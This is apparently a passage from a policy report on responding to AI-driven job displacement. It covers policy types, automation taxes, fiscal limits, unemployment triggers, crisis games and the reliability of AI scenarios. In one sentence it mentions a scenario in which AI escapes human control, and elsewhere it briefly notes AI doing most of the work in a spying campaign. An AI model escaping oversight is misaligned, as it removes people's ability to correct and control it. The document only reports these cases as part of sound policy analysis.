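A long list of policies is easier to use if officials can see which ones serve similar purposes. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) groups responses to AI's effects on workers into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. The table applies these labels, in their everyday sense, to policies from the examples and exercises above.

| Type | What it changes | Examples | Where it may do badly |
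|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | How fast firms replace people | Strict limits, a tax on automation, a pause on AI agents | Slow adoption, where it gives up gains to prevent a small problem |
| Steer | How firms use AI | Purchasing rules, collective bargaining, funding for tools that assist workers | A fast boom in which replacing people is much cheaper |
| Buffer | What happens to people's incomes | Unemployment insurance, a negative income tax | A severe shock that reduces the revenue it needs |
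| Shift | What people train for, what governments tax and who owns capital | Retraining, less reliance on taxes on wages, public investment funds | A sudden shock, because it takes years |

Policy types are worth combining because their weaknesses differ. A buffer can support people while they retrain, and a mild brake can limit how many need support at once. Several policies of the same type would add much less, because they can fail together. A retraining grant, a training tax credit and subsidised apprenticeships would all fail if employers were not hiring.

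Some policies belong to more than one type. A tax on automation slows replacement and raises money for buffers, but it cannot do both fully, because a tax that stopped firms from automating would raise nothing.

### The case for acting on deployment

The main argument for brakes and steers is that firms may replace more workers than is good even for business. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this as an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Displaced workers spend less, and the firm that replaced them bears only a small part of the lost sales.

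Suppose ten firms sell mainly to one another's workers. One of them can replace an employee with AI and save £10,000 a year, but the employee then spends less, which reduces the ten firms' profits by £15,000 in total, or £1,500 each. The firm gains £8,500 overall, and the other nine lose £13,500 between them. If every firm does the same, each saves £10,000 and loses £15,000.

A tax of £13,500 for each job replaced would charge the firm for the losses it causes other firms, so the firm would keep the employee. Unlike a ban, the tax would still let a firm automate where AI saved £20,000, because that is more than the total loss of £15,000.

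Neither a basic income nor a tax on capital income solves this problem in the model. People receive the basic income whether or not the firm automates, so it does not affect the firm's choice. A 25 per cent tax on profits would reduce the firm's gain from £8,500 to £6,375, but automating would still pay. Retraining and giving workers shares in firms partly solve the problem, because displaced workers then have more to spend. The model's only measure of a policy is total profits, so the case for the tax would be stronger still if workers' welfare also counted.

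However, the argument weakens if shareholders or investors replace the lost spending, as in Paper Prosperity. The externality then shrinks, and a tax set at £13,500 would be too high. The tax would also be hard to collect, because an inspector can count dismissals but not the people a firm would have hired without AI. A foreign competitor could automate without paying the tax and sell into the same market, unless the government also taxed its products.

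Policies may also be harder to introduce later, which is a separate reason to act early. Participants in the global discussions at the July workshop strongly resisted a pause on AI agents already in use, and preferred to address risks through design and regulation before deployment. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about lost leverage also supports acting early, because people who have lost their bargaining power may be unable to insist on compensation.

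### The case for compensating afterwards

The first argument for buffers is that nobody knows how big the problem is. In December 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, and the chip company NVIDIA published the final report of their joint task force, *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*. According to the report, AI has not caused mass unemployment. Entry-level hiring has stalled in some fields, but the causes are disputed, and AI may change the tasks within jobs without changing how many jobs exist. A strict limit on automation would therefore bring a sure loss to prevent one that may not happen. In the ministry's example, the sure loss is 35 points in slow adoption and 31 in the governed boom.

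The task force still thinks it prudent to prepare for difficult scenarios. It makes 19 recommendations and wants governments to design or implement them within about two years. One would create a data partnership, led by the Department of Labor, to track AI adoption, hiring and wages. Three would widen access to AI, for example through subsidised accounts for students and small businesses, and six concern education. The others are meant to help workers and spread prosperity. The task force proposes setting measurable thresholds in advance and expanding support for workers if the labour market crosses them.

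The data partnership comes close to a no-regret policy, because every other policy depends on knowing what is happening. Wider access to AI is less clearly a no-regret policy, because it could help small firms compete with large ones in the governed boom but speed up replacement in the ungoverned boom. Wider access would benefit NVIDIA in both scenarios, because more use of AI means more demand for chips.

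Other companies accept that buffers may not be enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* starts with larger unemployment insurance, help for particular sectors and relief for basic needs. If AI became a general substitute for human labour, the company thinks policymakers would also need to consider the pace of its rollout, and might reward firms for keeping job losses gradual. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, it expects governments would need new taxes and lasting income support, though it is less certain about what would work. Anthropic therefore allows for slowing the rollout, but only in the more severe cases. By then many firms may already have reorganised around AI, so a slowdown might save few of the jobs it could have saved earlier.

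The two sides disagree partly about whether compensation would arrive. A score of 65 may be reasonable if a government passes the insurance law and secures its funding before the shock, but even 35 may be too high if it only promises to legislate later.

### Where the money would come from

Faster growth would not automatically pay for compensation. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines four scenarios for the US federal budget without giving them probabilities. In the most favourable, AI raises annual productivity growth in most of the private economy by half a percentage point, and everyone's income rises in proportion. GDP is about 16 per cent higher after thirty years. Federal debt still reaches about 136 per cent of GDP, compared with 175 per cent in official projections.

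Higher revenue relative to GDP contributes only two percentage points of that 39-point improvement. Thirty come from public spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Pensions already in payment, for instance, rise with prices, not wages. Lawmakers have usually let much of the rest of the budget keep pace with GDP, so Dynan and colleagues warn that the gain may be partly illusory. A finance minister who had promised that money to displaced workers could not also spend it on roads and schools.

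In their most severe scenario, 6 per cent fewer people work and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. These job losses build up at a moderate pace, whereas unemployment reaches 11.9 per cent by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. A budget that holds up in all four slower scenarios might therefore still fail in a fast one.

The negative income tax described earlier responds automatically to displacement, but it runs out of money in the scenarios where people need it most, unless the government can tax something other than wages. Suppose it is the only tax, and 1,000 adults each earn £40,000. Each pays £4,000 after the entitlement, which leaves £4 million for other public spending. If 250 of them lose all their earnings, the remaining workers pay £3 million and the 250 receive £3 million, so nothing is left for schools or hospitals.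 If 500 lose their earnings, the scheme is £4 million short.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish two kinds of capital income that a government could tax. The normal return is what investors need to make an investment worthwhile, after allowing for risk. Anything above that is economic rent. If investors need £5 million a year from a data centre and it earns £8 million, a 50 per cent tax on the £3 million of rent leaves them £6.5 million, so they would still build it. A 50 per cent tax on the whole £8 million leaves them £4 million, so they would not build it. In principle, taxing rent raises money without discouraging investment.

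Tax officials would have to estimate what return investors needed, and companies would have an incentive to exaggerate it. If many suppliers competed, as in the UK's Open Frontier scenario, there might also be little rent to tax. The tax would raise the most in a future like Big AI, where a few companies dominate, but only for countries with the power to tax them. A country that imports its AI may have to rely on taxing what people buy, or on an international agreement.

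A fixed basic income would also soon become irrelevant if AI made the economy grow very fast, as Growiec and colleagues point out. At growth of 15 per cent a year, a payment worth a quarter of average income would be worth an eighth of it after five years. They suggest linking the payment to total output or to the capital stock, so that people share in the growth. But this also commits more of the revenue. If a government raised £3 from every £100 of capital and paid £1 of it back as basic income, only £2 would remain for everything else, however large the economy became.

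They also note that a basic income is expensive and could discourage work, although near-full automation might make some form of it necessary. Its ranking therefore depends on the scenario. A targeted buffer would probably do better where employers still need most people, because lost work is a real drawback there. Discouraging work matters very little if AI does nearly everything.

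## Deciding when to act

A government that prepares a policy for a bad scenario also has to decide what would start the policy. An indicator is something planners measure regularly to see which scenario events are following, such as how many graduates employers hire. A trigger is a measurable condition, set in advance, that starts a policy once it is met. Graduate hiring would become part of a trigger if a law provided income support whenever hiring stayed 20 per cent below its 2025 level for six months.

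The United States has used an unemployment trigger since 1970. People in a state can claim benefits for longer when the share of insured workers already claiming them reaches 5 per cent and is at least 120 per cent of its average over the same period in the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high but stopped rising, so the second condition would have ended the extra weeks while millions of people still had no work. Congress therefore let states compare the share with the previous three years instead.

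### Which signal for which policy

Sarma and colleagues separate three events: somebody demonstrates that AI can do a task, organisations deploy it, and society changes as a result. Years can pass between them, so different policies should follow different signals:

- Safety and security policies should follow demonstrated capability. A model that can help somebody design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. Governments therefore need access to models before release.
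- Labour and education policies can follow measured effects on jobs, wages and productivity.
- Support for research, infrastructure and skills should not wait for a signal, because stopping and restarting long projects is expensive.

Suppose a model shows in 2027 that it can prepare a company's accounts unaided. By 2029 a third of accountancy firms let it do so without a person checking, and by 2031 accountants' pay is falling. A government would start income support four years early if it acted on the 2027 result, and safety testing four years late if it waited for pay to fall.

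Sarma and colleagues assign no policies specifically to deployment, which leaves a gap in the oversight of economic use. In this example, 2029 would be a good time for the competition authority to ask how many suppliers the accountancy firms depend on. In 2027 there would be no market to investigate, and by 2031 the firms might find it hard to switch suppliers.

Their proposed indicators have a similar gap. They would track reasoning ability, the automation of AI research, investment in computing, abilities relevant to national security, and economic usefulness. Only the last concerns how people use AI, and it covers productivity and adoption but not who receives the gains.

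Capability indicators can also move much faster than economic ones. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that leading models were well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September, models had reached 94 per cent, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026).

Sarma and colleagues doubt that such milestones should start policies automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were expected to challenge it for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what a milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate. They would use most indicators to prompt a review. That seems right for a mathematics score, which has only a remote link to anybody's income, but less convincing for unemployment benefits,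 where the indicator is closely linked to the harm and a delay leaves people without money.

### The timing problem

Economic data may not show which scenario is unfolding until late. Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios that barely diverge before 2028. They describe AI's effects on the American labour market so far as relatively muted, which fits a modest scenario but also the very beginning of an extreme one. By 2030, AI adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the unemployment rate in the modest scenario, and the official US survey cannot reliably detect a monthly change smaller than about two tenths of a point.

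An invented example shows the possible effects of waiting. A country with a labour force of 10 million has 4 per cent unemployment in 2028. Unemployment passes 6 per cent in January 2029, reaches 12 per cent a year later and stays there. The government wants to pay £1,000 a month to people who lose their jobs, starting when unemployment has been at least 6 per cent for three months. Setting up the scheme takes 18 months from the day the law passes.

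| Date | Law passed after the trigger | Law passed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | No action | Parliament passes the scheme |
| December 2028 | No action | Officials finish the payment system |
| April 2029 | March figures meet the trigger, and ministers draft a bill | March figures meet the trigger |
| May 2029 | Parliament debates the bill | First payments |
| October 2029 | Parliament passes the law | Payments continue |
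| April 2031 | First payments | Payments continue |

The late scheme starts 23 months after the early one. During those months, an average of about 700,000 more people are out of work than in 2028. They receive roughly £16 billion in total under the early law and nothing from the scheme under the late one. By April 2031 some will have spent their savings or lost their homes.

But the early law passed in June 2027, when the economic data could not have justified it. Parliament had to treat it as insurance, accepting that the payment system might never be used. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, likewise argues that uncertainty about AI's pace does not excuse a failure to legislate. Sarma and colleagues make the practical argument that labour policy can wait for evidence of harm, but the money, training places and benefit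 systems behind it take years to put in place.

An 18-month delay is not inevitable. Britain's furlough scheme started quickly largely because the tax authority already held employers' payroll records. A government could build the payment system early and decide later whether to pay. That would be easier to get through parliament than a full scheme, though politicians would still have to agree quickly in a crisis. The American benefit trigger partly supports the doubts raised at the Partnership on AI's July workshop about whether governments would prepare before a crisis. Congress created the trigger during a recession, but it has worked automatically in later ones.

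### False alarms

The economist Claudia Sahm designed a trigger for sending money to households early in a recession. It is met when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. The trigger closely matched past recessions, but it was also met in the summer of 2024, and no recession followed. Part of that rise in unemployment came from people joining the labour force faster than employers hired them.

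Planners can make a trigger stricter to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more emergencies. Suppose that 20 of 100 possible futures involve severe job losses and the other 80 involve mild ones. A sensitive trigger goes off in 16 of the severe futures and 8 of the mild ones, so a third of its alarms are false. A strict trigger goes off in 10 severe futures and 2 mild ones, so only a sixth of its alarms are false, but it misses half of the emergencies.

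How readily a government acts should depend on how easily it can undo the policy. Extra unemployment benefits can stop when unemployment falls, so a sensitive trigger makes sense for them. Closing a training course is much harder to reverse. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that training and career pipelines could collapse if governments or employers assume that permanent automation is close. A country could then run short of essential workers. Something like this could have happened in radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025, and training a new one takes about a decade.

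Waiting until everyone is certain is a bad way to avoid false alarms. In the worked example, unemployment would already be near 12 per cent by the time everyone was certain.

### Gaming the measure

People change their behaviour once money or legal duties depend on a number. If a rule applied to firms that dismissed 50 people because of AI, some would dismiss 49, let temporary contracts expire or blame weak sales. If the same dismissals earned a subsidy, firms would attribute nearly all of them to AI. Employers' explanations for layoffs are already disputed even without such incentives, so they would make a poor trigger.

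Tests of AI's abilities have their own weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years, and that test questions have leaked into the data used to train models. They also see the automation of AI research as the most important early sign of rapid progress, but only the AI companies can measure it well. A company may not want to publish a figure that could bring regulation or hurt its reputation. If rules took effect once 50 per cent of AI research was automated, whether they applied would also depend heavily on which tasks the company counted as research.

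Governments can manipulate triggers too. A finance ministry that wants to avoid paying can move people from unemployment benefits to sickness benefits, which lowers the number of unemployment claimants without increasing employment. A safer approach combines measures from sources that no single party controls, such as tax records, household surveys and vacancy data, and has an independent statistics office decide whether they meet the trigger. Sarma and colleagues also want frequent updates, since an annual assessment could miss most of a rapid change.

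### What the labour data of 2026 can tell apart

The labour-market research published in late 2026 is a good test of these indicators. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records of millions of American workers up to June and found no widespread job displacement. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less-exposed peers. The gap had widened steadily for a year, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

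That figure compares two groups, so it does not give the number of jobs lost. A 19 per cent gap would mean that employment in the exposed group had fallen by 19 per cent if employment in the less-exposed group had not changed, but by only about 11 per cent if it had risen by 10 per cent. A young programmer who takes a job in a care home also widens the gap twice, by leaving one group and joining the other.

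The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, found that America had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied, mainly because employers had held back on hiring rather than dismissed people. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) therefore suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. However, the 1.5 million figure depends on the assumed trend. In an economy with 70 million white-collar jobs, expecting growth of 1 per cent a year rather than 0.7 per cent adds about 1.3 million jobs to the trend after six years.

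Data on graduates link AI's effects more closely to what people studied. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks this strengthens the case that AI is responsible but does not rule out another cause, the technology industry's retreat from its earlier hiring boom, which would also hurt computing graduates.

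Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that hiring into permanent jobs had fallen more for young people in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians also had more trouble getting hired in jobs with little exposure to AI, suggesting a broader cause, such as a weak economy. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other studies date the fall in hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain from 2022. ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year, after interest rates had been rising for months.

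Most of these studies rely on a correlation. As Brookings explains, researchers score each occupation by how much of its work AI could do or already does, then check whether employment has changed more in occupations with high scores. Those occupations have other features in common, and they include many office jobs that are sensitive to interest rates. A larger fall in hiring in high-scoring occupations is therefore a reason to suspect AI, but it does not show how much AI contributed.

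Even proof that AI had caused the whole decline would not identify a scenario. Junior jobs disappear in four of the five UK scenarios, so a fall in junior hiring cannot tell those four apart. Steady demand for experienced staff does not rule out Transformation Economy either. Better indicators would take different values in different scenarios:

- whether the fall in hiring spreads beyond the sectors where it began
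- how many displaced workers find a job within a year, and at what wage
- whether firms that adopt AI sell more or mainly employ fewer people
- how income-tax revenue changes relative to national income
- how much domestic firms pay to foreign AI suppliers

The last two would also give an early sign of who is gaining, which none of the employment studies measured.

The evidence shows that a slowdown in hiring could go on for years without meeting the unemployment trigger in the worked example. A trigger based on young people's hiring would react sooner, but in Canada an ordinary slump might have set it off and started a programme meant for AI displacement. One solution is to pay people who lose income, whatever the cause, and use the AI studies only for decisions that depend on the cause, such as whether to tax automation.

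### Writing out what happens next

Planners can find some of these problems without waiting for data. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (Turner and Kokotajlo, 2025) recommends writing a detailed, plausible scenario in which a proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone is missing a chance to serve their own interests. If the writer cannot complete a plausible scenario, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

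Turner and Kokotajlo give the example of retraining office workers after AI has automated all knowledge work. The workers might move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers want a person. The scenario's writer then has to ask whether there are enough such jobs, and how soon automated researchers would build robots that could do the manual ones. Turner and Kokotajlo conclude that retraining is a bad response to AI of this kind. That conclusion depends on the assumption about AI, and retraining could turn out well in a future where AI improves slowly.

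The income scheme from the worked example can go through the same test. Parliament passes it in 2027. In 2028 firms stop hiring trainees, many of whom stay in education or take part-time jobs, so unemployment remains at 5 per cent. In 2029 income-tax revenue falls and the finance ministry borrows from the scheme's unused fund. Unemployment does not reach 6 per cent until 2030, when the fund is half empty. The story suggests changing the trigger to include people who want more hours and protecting the fund by law.

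The AI Futures Project applied the method to its own recommendations in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything. They make AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends that the two countries adopt the plan and predicts what would happen if they did. Writing the story changed the project's priorities. Turner and Kokotajlo wanted a pause in AI development, but realised that neither country could yet check whether the other was complying, so they added a crash programme for verification earlier in the plot.

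The political steps are the most doubtful. Csaba Tóth, a reader commenting on the *AI 2040* launch post (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), objected that the scenario assumes political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of a race with China by 2028. Tóth also thought it overlooked an obvious move, a government takeover of the AI companies, which has precedents in American law and history. This omission is serious by the method's own standard, because a scenario in which nobody takes a popular option has failed to follow an incentive. Plan A also leaves little room for delay, since the agreement comes only a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive.

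Turner and Kokotajlo accept that a plausible success story does not show that a policy is good overall. They compare it to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but which is not enough to win the contract. Requiring such a story also suits comprehensive plans better than modest ones. A liability law that might prevent some harmful products should not be rejected just because it does nothing about an international race.

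### RAND's crisis games

In a game, the players decide what happens next, and they may do something that a writer working alone, who controls every character, never considered. RAND's 26 games about economic disruption had players from government, business and civil society and used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society".

The games are part of a larger series called Day After AGI. Girven, one of its organisers, describes each exercise as a two-hour tabletop discussion meant to improve preparedness, not to predict events. When he wrote, the series had reached 52 sessions and more than 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 players per session. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), who reported on a different scenario in the series, write that players in each exercise face an acute crisis that is also a signpost on the way to transformative AI. A facilitator plays the US National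 Security Advisor and leads the discussion of what the crisis means and how to respond.

According to Sytsma, the main conclusion of the economic games is that disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. Besides warning about safety nets, players identified capabilities and prewritten response plans that they thought governments would need before such a crisis. This supports passing the law early, as in the worked example, because a government that has to design a benefit during the crisis loses months.

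The agreement between games is weaker evidence than it seems from the number 26. The same organisation designed both scenarios. The players also began after the crisis had happened, so the games cannot show how likely such a crisis is. Two hours is too short to find out whether a ministry could deliver payments in practice. The players' warnings about safety nets are expert judgements about a situation nobody has experienced.

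An older series of games has similar limits. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, run over four years, in which players explore possible AI futures. They reported that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Their evidence was the experience of the people who ran the games, who may remember the dramatic sessions best. Some of the patterns may also come from the game's rules.

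RAND could test the value of preparation more directly by varying only whether an income scheme is already in law. It could assign players to groups at random, start half the groups with the scheme and half without it, and give every group the same crisis. Observers would record how long each group took to agree on support, how many people the support reached and what the group gave up to pay for it. A large difference between the two sets of groups would be better evidence for legislating early than more warnings that time is short.

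## How far AI scenarios can be trusted

Because a scenario has no probability to score, people who call one successful may mean any of these:

- Accuracy: events followed the story.
- Coverage: the set as a whole included the important developments, even if no single story did.
- Better decisions: people who used the scenarios chose better than they would have without them.

A scenario can be accurate without changing decisions, or lead to useful preparations even if it never happens. Shell's planners were right about the 1973 oil shock, but most of the company's decision centres did not act on the warning. A finance ministry might build an emergency payment system because of an AI scenario that never happens, then need it in a pandemic.

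It is reasonable to judge a story that follows one dated timeline by its accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo has assessed his own *What 2026 looks like* in the Asterisk piece *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Accuracy makes little sense as a test of five contrasting futures, because they cannot all come true.

### Whether scenarios improve decisions

Few researchers have directly tested whether scenario planning works. Most of the evidence comes from case studies, which seldom include companies that planned carefully but still failed.

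Experiments show that scenarios change people's judgements. *Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993) found that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios. That is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow. In a study by Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015), transport experts rated a long-term investment higher after considering a scenario in which it was useful, and lower after one in which it was not. Those who considered several scenarios tended to prefer flexible options. The choice of scenarios can therefore influence a decision even when nobody claims that any of them is likely.

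It is much harder to show that the new judgements are better. In 2008, researchers rated how well large European companies prepared for the future, then checked the companies' results in 2015 (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018). The best-prepared companies were a third more profitable than the average. But well-run companies may simply plan more, and the study covered foresight in general, not only scenarios.

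The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used its AI scenarios and regularly ask for them. This shows there is demand for the scenarios. Finding out whether they improve decisions would require comparing similar policies that officials developed with and without them, and waiting several years for the results.

### The first UK set after three years

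Coverage is easier to check. GO-Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023 and listed "turning points in 2025" that would lead to each one. It did not publish the scenarios until April 2025, and replaced them in June 2026. The table compares the main turning points with what happened.

| Scenario from 2023 | Turning points for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts chip supplies, and open-source developers succeed with systems that need less computing power | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that cost far less to train than Western ones, without a war cutting off chips |
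| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow, specialised AI | The largest technology companies more than doubled their investment between 2023 and 2025, and AI became more general |
| AI Wild West | Criminals get ready-made AI tools, and authoritarian states sell cheap, capable AI abroad | China took the lead in open-weight models, and Anthropic reported a Chinese spying campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work |
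| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A new architecture ends doubts about progress, and a medical breakthrough wins over the public | Models that reason before they answer kept progress going, but public opinion did not swing in AI's favour |
| AI Disappoints | Investors pull out, start-ups collapse and a brief financial crisis follows | Outside funding for AI companies more than tripled |

The GO-Science scenarios were fairly accurate about cheap open models and misuse, but poor on investment and how general AI would become. Their plots held up less well than their background assumptions, which were that models would keep improving, a few companies would stay at the frontier and existing harms would grow.

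It also warned that the real future would probably contain elements of all five scenarios. That warning is sensible, but it makes the set almost impossible to prove wrong, because some element will nearly always come true. A stricter test is whether something important happened that none of the scenarios would have prepared a department for.

The speed of progress is the clearest case. In AI Disappoints, AI in 2030 still struggles with multi-step tasks and needs close supervision, but AI had passed that level by early 2026. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, the scenario with the most capable AI, a system in 2030 can work on one task for several days or weeks. Some experts told GO-Science that this scenario was implausible by 2030, yet AI was finishing day-long software tasks by December 2026. A department that used only the middle of the range would have planned for AI that was already out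 of date.

The first set of scenarios also missed the role of the American government. In Knife Edge, private companies hold enormous power and governments wonder how to respond. In June 2026, the American government forced a company to withdraw a finished model, and none of the five narratives includes such an event.

Knife Edge assumes that businesses use advanced AI very widely. In early 2026, only about one in four British firms used AI, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. A scenario with capable AI and patchy use would describe 2026 better, but the replacement set doesn't include one either.

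The new set is also already becoming outdated. Slow Burn and Open Frontier assume that AI in 2030 cannot make breakthroughs on its own and has trouble producing original insights. Three months after publication, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. These scenarios may still be right about medicine or engineering, where progress depends on physical experiments, but not about mathematics.

### What energy planners missed

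British energy planning has a longer record than AI scenario planning. Gas generated almost none of Britain's electricity in 1990 and about 40 per cent by 2000. Better turbines and North Sea gas made this possible, but so did policy. Britain privatised the electricity industry, and the European Community lifted its restrictions on burning gas in power stations. A planner who varied only fuel prices and technology could easily have missed the change.

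*Energy scenario choices* (Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues, 2016) reviewed British energy scenarios from the 1970s onwards and found that they strongly reflected the debates of their time. The AI scenarios of 2023 do too. Scarce chips, high inflation and a shortage of training data were all in the news that year, and they cause much of what happens in three of the five scenarios.

Planners can look for this bias by asking which of their uncertainties they would have listed five years earlier. They also need to revise AI scenarios more often than energy scenarios. A power station can run for 40 years, which slows change in the energy system. The first British set of AI scenarios needed replacing after three years.

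### Forecasters who expected too little

The British planners were not alone in underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with events. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects) underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

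| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 40 per cent by the end of 2025, 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
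| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd says he erred because AI began improving faster in 2024 and he expected it to slow down again. If most forecasters made the same mistake, the five errors in the table are not independent.

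Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, against an actual score of 40.7 per cent. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Small errors about the rate of progress matter much more over five years than over one.

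If METR's figure of 12 hours for software tasks in February 2026 doubled every seven months, the average pace since 2019, it would reach nearly two working years by the end of 2030. If it doubled every three months, as it has since early 2024, it would reach almost 4,000 working years, though the measure would mean little by then. If progress stopped, it would stay at 12 hours. Planners should therefore vary the rate of progress and work out the level of capability from that. They should also check that their slowest scenario does not describe AI that already exists.

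Todd adds that *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of extremely rapid progress, has been among the most accurate guides, with events moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the story. Planners who left it out as too extreme would have lost one of their best scenarios. Its accuracy so far is weak evidence about its later chapters, in which AI escapes human control.

However, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by late 2026. A set of scenarios should therefore include higher levels of AI capability, but still treat slow economic change as a serious possibility even when AI is very capable.

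### Why detailed stories seem likely

A story becomes more convincing as its author adds details, but each detail also makes it less probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the mistake of judging the more detailed story more probable the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment they published in 1983, they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, although every future with both events also includes the break in relations.

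Transformation Economy could have the same effect. Suppose rapid adoption has a 50 per cent chance, mass job losses have a 40 per cent chance if it happens, and weak demand has a 30 per cent chance of cancelling growth if both happen. The chance of the first two events is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent, and the chance of all three is 6 per cent. Yet the full story may well seem more likely than the first two events alone, because weak demand explains why the job losses would do so much damage.

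Scenario planners can answer that they do not ask anyone to believe the story. Schoemaker even argues that the fallacy is useful, because a convincing story makes overconfident managers take seriously a future they had dismissed. This works only if readers see several equally detailed stories. Harmful scenarios may also be more convincing than beneficial ones, since members of the public who discussed the 2023 scenarios with GO-Science's researchers found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. Planners can limit the problem by asking readers to judge separate events, such as mass job losses, instead of whole narratives.

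### Authors who have an interest in the result

An AI company has reason to describe powerful AI, which attracts investors, and to play down its harms, which attract regulators. Anthropic's economic model includes a scenario with very high unemployment, so it is not simply favorable to the company. But its assumption of competitive markets rules out the possibility that AI companies become rich by overcharging everyone else. There are good technical reasons for that assumption, though an independent team might still have dropped it first.

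Governments have interests too. The British scenario sets leave out new British policy for a sound reason, but this also spares ministers from scenarios in which their own policy makes matters worse.

Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They cite the FrontierMath test. OpenAI paid for it and had access to most of the problems and answers, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its score. Independence is not easy to achieve even for Sarma and colleagues, who used language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write most of the first draft of their own report, then checked and revised it.

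An author's vested interest is a reason to examine a scenario's assumptions, but it does not prove them wrong. Company leaders had the most to gain from optimism, yet in Todd's comparison their forecasts of AI progress were more accurate than those of superforecasters. Readers are safer using several sets of scenarios from authors with different interests, such as a union, an AI company and a finance ministry.

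### Scenarios that change events

Forecasts can influence what they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip makers came to treat it as a timetable and invested heavily to avoid falling behind. Similarly, a vivid story about a race between the United States and China could persuade each government that the other has already started. A scenario of mass automation could persuade employers to stop training juniors before AI can replace anyone.

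Scenarios can also be written to influence events. If a scenario about lost tax revenue persuades a finance ministry to reform its taxes in time, the crisis never comes and the scenario looks wrong, which is another reason not to judge scenarios by accuracy alone. Because scenarios can have this effect, their authors bear some responsibility for what they leave out. For example, a scenario about a race is less likely to cause one if another scenario in the set shows how the two sides could avoid it.

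### What expert exercises can show

In the game Intelligence Rising, players run governments and technology companies that are trying to develop radically transformative AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe how an outside specialist questioned the three lead facilitators, who are among the paper's authors, about 43 games and almost 200 hours of play.

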